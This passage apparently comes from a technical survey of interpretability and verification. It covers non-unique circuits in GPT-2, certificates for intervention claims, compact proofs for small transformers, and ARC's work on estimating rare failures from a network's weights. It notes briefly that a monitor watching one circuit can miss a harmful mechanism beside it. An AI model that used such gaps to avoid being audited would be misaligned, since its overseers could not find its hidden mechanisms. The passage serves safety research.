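| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

(Hadad and colleagues give {v1, …, v5} as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the match, so it is locally minimal too.)

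The stronger grades take more work. With n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take n². To look for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues first collect groups of components, where removing any one group breaks the match. If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group. The size of the smallest set that does this is then a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If that set is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit.

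The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} both reproduce the network exactly but share no components. The circuit {v1} copies x2, while {v2, v4} computes x1 and x1 XOR x2 and combines them to recover x2. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are faithful.

Stricter tests do not easily distinguish these two circuits. If the components outside a circuit take their values from any one donor, those values still cancel and the circuit still outputs x2, so each circuit is sufficient on its own. Testing which circuit the network needs does not help either, because the network fails when either one is removed. The components left after removing v1 always cancel to 0, as do those left after removing v2 and v4.

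If each component outside the circuit can take its value from a different donor, leaving out any of v1 to v5 allows the output to flip. The only minimal circuit is then {v1, …, v5}, but that is almost the whole network.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Trained networks can also contain many circuits that produce the same behaviour, not just artificial networks with duplicated parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 536 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations for the network.

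Méloux and colleagues also found that the number of explanations grows with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the count but did not make the explanation unique.

For language models, the standard test case is indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet both are 100% accurate. Removing either circuit leaves the rest of the network with an accuracy of about 46%,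 so each seems both sufficient and necessary, like {v1} and {v2, v4}.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task, but their method may exaggerate how many of these GPT-2 itself uses. The search chooses among more than 30,000 connections, and setting nearly all of them to zero puts the model in a state it never enters in normal use. If a circuit succeeds in that state, its connections can do the task, but the intact model may not do it that way.

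He and colleagues tested the same task with a milder intervention and got a more definite answer. Attention heads in a language model copy information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from a donor sentence that has a different answer, and left the rest of the model running. A set of heads counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the donor's answer more than 90% of the time. In each of five models with GPT-2's architecture, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. Whether a circuit is unique therefore depends on the test as well as on the network.

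Other results suggest that published circuits depend on the method and data used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two methods of finding circuits, scoring overlap from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The two methods found circuits with an overlap of 0.23 for the same task, while one of the methods found circuits with an overlap of 0.56 for two different tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports separate circuits for variants of the same task. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Models may also run several mechanisms at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of parallel pathways in a 7-billion-parameter model.

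Whether it matters that an explanation is not unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues point out that such an explanation can still be useful if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people to control it. A monitor that watches one faithful circuit may work well enough on familiar inputs, but an auditor who wants to rule out a harmful mechanism needs more evidence, because finding one harmless circuit does not show that there is no harmful one beside it. In Yavuz's study, for example, 17 of the 28 cases where the swap succeeded had two non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each change the preferred answer alone.

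### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network, rather than finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. For the comparison task, the algorithm might compute d = x1 − x2 and answer "x1 is larger" if d is positive. The researcher proposes a map from the network's internal state to d. They then replace d in the algorithm with its value on a donor, make the corresponding replacement in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. If they agree for every replacement, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

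The result depends on how flexible the map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on the map, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal states. The map can then recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and select a new state that gives the required output, so in effect the map runs the algorithm with almost no contribution from the network.

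This also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. These models could not identify indirect objects at all, but the maps still made them match an algorithm for that task on 100% of held-out replacements.

A match can still be informative, because the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even flexible maps matched one of three algorithms only about half the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, so a match through a simple map is better evidence. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks can. It seems reasonable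 to allow only linear maps and to repeat the search on a network with random weights, since a match there too would make the original match weak evidence.

Even a simple map can lead to the wrong conclusion when the inputs vary too little. Suppose the researcher reads d from Network B as h1 − 2, and takes both inputs and donors from the training data, where x2 is always 2. Every replacement then has the same effect in B as in the algorithm, so B appears to compute x1 − x2. A donor such as (3, 5) would expose the mistake. Its d is −2, so the algorithm outputs "x1 is not larger", but B outputs the opposite.

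### How many interventions a claim needs

For models too large to verify, claims about mechanism rest on a sample of interventions. He and colleagues calculate how large the sample must be. They define a certificate as a procedure that keeps running interventions and may stop at any time to assert the claim. The probability that it ever asserts a false claim must be at most α. If the claim is true and the procedure is sure to assert it eventually, the average number of interventions is at least

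log(1/α) / D*

where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the information distance from the network to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of the sum over a of w_a · KL(P_a ‖ P′_a)

Here a is a type of intervention, w_a is the share of trials spent on it, and θ′ is any mechanism for which the claim is false. P_a and P′_a are the outcome probabilities in the real network and in θ′. KL measures how much they differ, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials optimally.

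For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum is about 3 / 0.01 = 300 interventions. This is roughly the number needed to support the claim that swapping a certain head works more than 90% of the time when the true rate is 94%. If the true rate were 98%, the minimum would be about 58, and at 91% it would be about 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90% requires about four times as many interventions. If D* is zero, as when the researcher observes only the outputs of two networks that compute the same function, no number of trials is enough.

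He and colleagues applied this to ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in random seed. All ten were 91–99% accurate at identifying indirect objects. In one run with 99% accuracy, a single head was sufficient to carry the answer. In another, with 97% accuracy, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. The mechanism also changed during a single run. The size of the smallest set found changed twelve times while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

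Researchers usually estimate a success rate from a batch of prompts and report a circuit if the estimate passes the threshold. He et al. tested this method in models with GPT-2's architecture, using cases where the true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The estimates wrongly passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Sampling noise alone can produce errors this often. If a set of heads succeeds on 89.5% of prompts, the chance of more than 90 successes in 100 trials is about 39%. No certificate supported a false claim in 3,600 trials.

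They then tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks involving indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims that at most a given number of heads suffice, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted with 80% confidence. Finding the candidate sets took far more interventions, about 8 million.

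One example is enough to prove that a small set of heads suffices, but proving that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Where both proofs succeeded, the minimum size is known exactly. One model needs exactly two heads to recall capitals, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each need three. All three models are at least 99.9% accurate.

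These certificates support only narrow claims. The intervention replaces heads only at the last word, so it identifies the components that deliver the answer there, but earlier parts of the model may have done most of the computation that produced it. The rates also hold only for the prompts and donors that the researcher samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this limit explicit by requiring researchers to report the input and intervention distributions for every score. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if the researcher watches the results and decides when to stop.

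### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Equally accurate networks can differ internally, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation the same. They count two networks as similar if a linear map can turn the internal states of one into those of the other. The pair scores 1 if a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

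They first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

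With this method, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one. But for language models, the variants depend on a known circuit. If the model has a second circuit for the same task, changing the components outside the first may damage the second. Two networks can also share a wrong interpretation. Network C's score is 1.1 times network B's, so a linear map turns one score into the other, and the method should treat the two networks as equivalent.

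### A faithful circuit for a wrong rule

For Network B, a verifier could prove that h1 and the constant 2 reproduce every score for inputs from 0 to 5, whatever value h2 takes. This is the only minimal faithful circuit, yet B is wrong on 26% of those inputs. The proof shows where B computes its answer, but not whether that computation is a good basis for the answer.

The circuit can still help an auditor who knows what h1 and h2 represent and which of them the answer should depend on. It leaves out h2, the only unit that carries x2, so B cannot be comparing the two numbers. The auditor could conclude this without trying an input that B gets wrong.

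That knowledge is harder to get in a language model. Suppose a certificate shows that one head delivers the name in the sentence about Anna and Tom. The model might have chosen "Anna" because Tom is giving the ball, or because Anna comes first. If the right name came first in every test sentence, swapping the head's output would give the same result under either rule. He and colleagues avoid this shortcut by varying which name appears twice, so the right answer is sometimes the first name and sometimes the second. They could do this because the shortcut is easy to foresee, but a certificate for the head would look the same if the model relied on a shortcut nobody had thought of.

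## Turning an explanation into a proof or an estimate of performance

Knowing how a network computes its answers can also make it less work to check whether they are right. Checking that Network A correctly compares every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 63 by running it on each pair takes 4,096 trials. But we can see from its weights that it computes x1 − x2, which is positive exactly when x1 is larger, so no trials are necessary.

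An explanation of a trained network usually covers most, but not all, of what the network does, and a claim about all inputs has to account for the rest. Researchers have either assumed the worst about the unexplained part, which gives a proof, or treated it as noise, which gives an estimate.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run every network on all of them and compare their proofs with the networks' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

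Gross and colleagues found that each network's single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. On the input 12, 60, 5, 59, the 60 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and the 59 nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 60. If the input is one 60 and three 59s, the 60 gets only 53%, and minor effects elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

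Some parts of the network do not fit this explanation. The head's attention depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and the last number also has a small effect on the output through a direct path. Setting the order-dependent part of the attention to zero raised average accuracy slightly, to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about 1 in 7,000 inputs.

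### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the number is a lower bound on that network's true accuracy. The explanation only guides the design of the program, so if the explanation is wrong, the bound will be too low but still valid.

The longest proof, brute force, runs the network on every input. The next one, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, checks only simplified inputs. For the input 10, 20, 40, 5, the proof keeps the largest number, 40, and also the last number, 5, because the network produces its answer at the last position. It then checks simpler inputs made from the same numbers, with at most one value besides those two, such as 10, 10, 40, 5 and 20, 20, 40, 5. Gross and colleagues use the fact that attention computes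 a weighted average to prove that a network that is right on all the simpler inputs is also right on the original. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64 to the fourth power to the order of 64 cubed.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since the head gives little attention to small numbers, the proofs treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the group has the most harmful effect any of its members could have. They also bound some parts of the network separately and add the results. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to powers of 2.

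| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified further | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The last column shows how many numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. A brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so it needs a separate score for each of 64 answers on each of 2^24 inputs, or 2^30 numbers in total.

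The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The last two proofs don't reduce the number of operations on networks this small. Gross and colleagues also found no way to bound the copying step with less computation, so every sub-cubic proof includes the full computation for that step.

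An ordinary test would be more useful to an engineer here. Running one of these networks on 3,000 random inputs would typically show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below about 0.3%. The proofs can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, but a bound of 95% or 70% is too low to be useful in practice. The proofs are more interesting as a measure of how much an explanation explains.

### How small errors ruin a bound

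In the patching experiments of the previous section, researchers replaced the values in the unexplained parts of a network with values from other inputs, or with zero. A proof has to allow for whichever values would lower performance the most. The shorter proofs lose much of their accuracy because they allow for combinations of values that never occur together.

For example, suppose the network is right whenever f + g is positive, where both f and g depend on a third quantity, y:

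- If y = 0, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1.
- If y = 1, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11.

The sum is never below 9. But a proof that bounds f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines the lowest f, which occurs only when y = 1, with the lowest g, which occurs only when y = 0. Moving the average of g for each y into f fixes this. Then f is 10 in both cases, the rest of g lies between −1 and 1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, the accuracy certified by the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

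The remedy works only if someone knows how the parts vary together. Suppose instead that 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1, and that the right answer leads by 5. If the signs are unrelated, the terms will usually add up to about 1 in either direction, which is too little to change the answer. But a proof must allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives 10, so it fails. The problem gets worse with depth. If each layer leaves errors about the same size on ordinary inputs but could double them in the worst case, a proof must allow for ten layers multiplying them by 1,024.

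Gross and colleagues had this problem with a single layer. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple because one component is about 620 times larger than the next. To save computation, they simplified the matrices one at a time and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices in full would have avoided this, but that was the computation they wanted to save. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not fix the problem, and proofs of this kind would remain limited to small networks.

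Even loose bounds can help in judging an explanation. For proofs of the same length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention came closer to the single component, which suggests that more faithful explanations give better bounds. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) used such bounds to test explanations of networks trained on group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five objects. Its new explanation gave a proof that took about a third as long as brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound.

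*Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (2024) extended the method to a layer of ReLUs, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lack. Its networks add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The paper explains each neuron as one thin rectangle under a curve, so the whole layer approximates the area under the curve. Bounding the layer's error then means bounding the error in a numerical integral, which takes much less work than checking every input.

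### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, no longer requires proof. It wants estimates that are usually close, so it can treat errors as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example with 100 terms, the estimate of their sum would be 0, give or take 1.

A mechanistic estimate of a network's performance comes from the network's weights and structure, without averaging over sampled inputs. The section on error rates contains an example, which adds the areas of two triangles to show that Network B is wrong on 26% of inputs from 0 to 5. Random sampling would need about 1,900 labelled inputs to get within about one percentage point of that figure. Both methods depend on the choice of inputs, though.

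The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the informal rule of never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network that takes n bits as input. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^n, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. Even if the network does always output 1, a mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why.

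This makes sampling look better, and for a single average it often is. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well if it has a good explanation. More exactly, for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, such that for every tolerance ε:

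- G takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² samples.
- G's average squared error is no larger than that of the samples:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

- G is mechanistic.

Here M(c, x) is the network's output, x is the random part of the input, and c is another part, the context, which specifies the question. G has to answer a randomly chosen question using an explanation written before the question was chosen. Without the context, the explanation could simply contain the answer. For example, suppose a network has an error rate of 10% and the budget is 10,000 samples, so that ε is 0.01. Sampling then has a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, and the inequality requires G to match it.

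The conjecture rests on the idea that an average far from its expected value must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then has to state only that the other 90 bits do not matter, and G can check the 1,024 cases. If there is time for only 512, G can check those and assume that half of the rest give 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

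ARC also conjectures that a second program could find the explanation by building it up while the network trains, in about the same time as the training itself. The explanation might be as long and unreadable as the network, because only the estimator has to use it. ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check the explanation either, and relies on the method being accurate on average over training runs. This is a considerable weakness for an auditor, because if the explanation leaves out a mechanism, the estimate could be badly wrong and nothing in the estimate would indicate the problem.

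*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes how ARC hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal condition. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property without judging what counts as mechanistic. After about a person-year of work on the conjecture, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of it, which the proof checker Lean confirmed. This makes the main version very likely false. The counterexample does not rule out the weaker matching sampling principle, but that principle still depends on the undefined word "mechanistic", so nobody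 can yet prove or refute it.

### Three networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests its ideas on very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of them trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden units after each.

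With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so this is the comparison task again. ARC's network for it has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. Its score for the second position is ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), the same formula as Network D in the previous section.

The trained network comes close to this. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each one the difference between the network's two scores is a·x1 − b·x2, where a and b are positive and depend on the region. In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, which contain the line where x1 equals x2, the network is always right only if a equals b. They differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the network's boundary slightly away from the true one. The network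 is wrong on the inputs between the two boundaries, which make up about 1/13,000 of all inputs. Measuring an error rate this low by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

To judge whether such an analysis amounts to full understanding, ARC uses what it calls surprise accounting. The analysis relies on checks of the weights, and each check has a cost in bits according to how unlikely its result would have been by chance. A result with a chance of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 2,048 costs 11 bits. For this network, the costs are:

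| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The total also includes any surprise about the accuracy that remains after the analysis, which is close to zero here because the calculation is almost exact. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. The idea is that training made the network unusual to a certain degree, and a full explanation should not need more coincidences than training can account for. Nobody has measured the optimisation for this network, but ARC considers 40 bits plausible because training probably did have to make a and b nearly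 equal. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight, so whether the network counts as fully understood is partly a matter of opinion.

Checking regions one at a time would not work for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Even at one bit per region, a list of every case would soon take up more space than the weights. The list would be correct, but it would not count as an explanation by this standard.

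The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries between cases to reduce the number of cases, and its estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network. The analysis also led to a handmade version with 99.99% accuracy, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right mechanism.

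The third network has 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3% on lists of ten numbers. One unit stores approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how far the latest exceeds it. After 1, 4, 2, 7, for example, the first holds 4 and the second holds 3. Other units compute the largest number with one earlier entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it uses 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units do not correspond to any of them. Eleven of the trained network's 16 units are largely unexplained, and the descriptions of the other five are approximate, with errors that ARC has not tracked.

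In January 2026 ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. The method also has to work on copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so one lucky guess would not count. With 10,000 random lists, sampling has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC wrote that matching sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". The estimators ARC has described since then are mainly for random networks and mathematical problems such as random logic formulas, and its May 2026 paper still lists trained networks as a key challenge.

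### Wide random networks

That paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs from a normal distribution. The network is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, like the small networks in the first section. Its weights are random, as they are before training begins.

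The method uses a description of how the values in one layer are distributed to calculate the same description for the next layer. The description consists of cumulants, which are statistics such as the average of each unit, the covariance of each pair of units, and higher-order terms that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. A weighted sum changes the cumulants in a simple way. A ReLU needs an approximation, which is good when its input is close to normal. If the input is exactly normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ReLU's average output can be calculated as 0.40 without running any samples.

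In a wide random network, each unit adds up many nearly unrelated values, so the sums are close to normally distributed and a few cumulants are enough to describe their distribution. Wu and colleagues prove that, with n units per layer, a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLUs.

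With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked the most cumulants. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The methods often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

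*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. None of these problems involves anything learned.

### Estimating rare failures

ARC does this research mainly to estimate the probability of failures that are too rare to appear in a test. By the rule of 3/n, testing is impractical for showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how a structural explanation would help. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while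 measuring each condition separately would take about 3 million.

The estimate in this example depends almost entirely on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual input causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A worst-case proof would have allowed for this, but a mechanistic estimate does so only if the explanation includes the common cause.

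Wu and colleagues tested their mechanistic method on rare events in random networks with three ReLU layers, where the event was a final value above 3. They compared it with sampling that used about the same computation, which allowed 5,695 samples. Once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling usually produces no events, and its error is larger than that of guessing zero. The mechanistic method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

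This is the best evidence so far that the frequency of unobserved events can be estimated from a network's weights. But the result is an average over random networks, whose units lack the correlations that training produces. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by two ARC researchers, studied small trained transformers. It found that importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output and corrects for the bias this introduces, did better than extrapolating from the network's internal values, and that both did better than plain sampling. For trained networks, a careful search may therefore remain the stronger method for some time.

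Winer describes how ARC would like to use such estimates. A program would monitor training and record the structure that the network acquires, an estimator would turn this record into a probability of catastrophic failure, and further training would reduce that probability. Wu and colleagues showed on a small scale that a network can be trained on an estimate. They trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16, without running samples through either. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

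The plan also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which in practice are known only through examples, and a function that decides whether an output is catastrophic. Both are hard to supply for a language model. These are the earlier problems of legal inputs and ground truth, and a better estimator would not solve either.

### What the 2026 contest found

Soon after the May 2026 paper, ARC and the programming-contest company AIcrowd invited others to improve on the paper's methods. Each entry received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average value of each unit in the final layer within a fixed number of operations. Entries could use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

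In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". A participant called jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311, gives more detail from the entrants' own reports. One team calculated that the standard formulas would have reached only about fifth place even if every approximation in them were replaced by the true value. Several leading entries instead ran the networks on 66,048 input directions, spread as evenly as possible.

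Some of the gains had no explanation. Two teams found that multiplying the formulas' answers by about 0.992 made their score three times better, and neither could derive the number. Such a correction is useful in a contest, but it would be risky in a safety estimate, since nobody knows when it will stop working.

The result is consistent with the May paper, whose method already did worse than sampling at eight layers. In his own comparison with plain sampling, jamesrahenry found that the depth at which sampling starts to do better rises from about 24 layers for 64 units to more than 48 for 1,024. For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make mechanistic methods more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October. Whichever method wins the second phase, the first showed that mechanistic estimates do not yet match the best sampling on even random networks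 that are deep and narrow enough.

### Whether to start with small networks

ARC argues that researchers should fully understand slightly complex networks before they try to understand language models. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a whole language model should first be able to explain a network of 432 parameters. Failure is also obvious in small networks. A researcher can give a plausible explanation of a large model and find examples that support it. But if an explanation of a small network yields a bound of only 30% when the network is 99.9% accurate, it clearly leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

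Others have concluded that full understanding is the wrong goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures its progress by experiment. On this view, a partial explanation that helps catch one kind of bad behaviour in a real model is worth more than a complete explanation of a toy model.

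The results so far support the critics on human understanding. ARC went from networks with 10 parameters to 32 and then got stuck at 432, while current language models have many billions. Compact proofs have covered one-layer networks, and their main difficulty gets worse with depth. ARC largely accepts this and wants algorithms to find and use the explanations instead. Since the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues have come to think it was a mistake to spend so much effort on a formal problem that AI systems could soon solve, and ARC is now putting more effort into concepts and infrastructure for such systems to use. If AI can easily produce long explanations, the number of parameters may matter less than it has so far.

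The case for ARC's programme therefore rests on algorithms that do not yet exist for trained networks. The programme could be useful without succeeding completely, because even a moderately good estimate of the probability of a rare failure would give information that ordinary tests cannot. But today these methods can be used only on networks that are very small or have random weights. For other networks, the practical options are still a held-out test, a deliberate search for failures, or a proof about a small region of inputs.

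## Checking whether a language model understands

Proofs and weight-based estimates do not yet work for full-size language models, so people mostly judge these models with tests, many of them designed for humans, such as exams and mathematics competitions. A student who passes an exam probably understands the subject, and it is tempting to conclude the same about a model. But nobody can check whether a model "understands" until someone says what the word requires. It could mean any of these testable properties:

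- The model uses a concept consistently. If it can state a rule, it also applies the rule correctly in other tasks.
- The model keeps track of how a domain is structured, such as which streets of a city connect.
- The model reaches its answers by the reasons it gives.

### Behavioural and mechanistic views

On a behavioural view, understanding depends only on what a system can do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's grasp of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a correct or incorrect use of the concept. The model understands the concept if f matches the correct function, f*, on every such piece of text.

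*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) defines understanding behaviourally, in terms of betting. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70% in an English true-or-false question and 50% in a Russian yes-or-no question. At those odds it would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns €1 if the claim is true, and sell the same bet for 50 cents, losing 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Understanding then means having coherent odds, which nobody can exploit like this. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the odds were almost coherent within one question format but not across formats. This relational check only compares a model's odds with each other, so a model with coherent but wrong odds would pass.

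On a mechanistic view, it also matters how the system produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend this view and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Amplifying it makes the model bring every conversation back to the bridge.
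- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model links features into facts and updates them when the situation changes.
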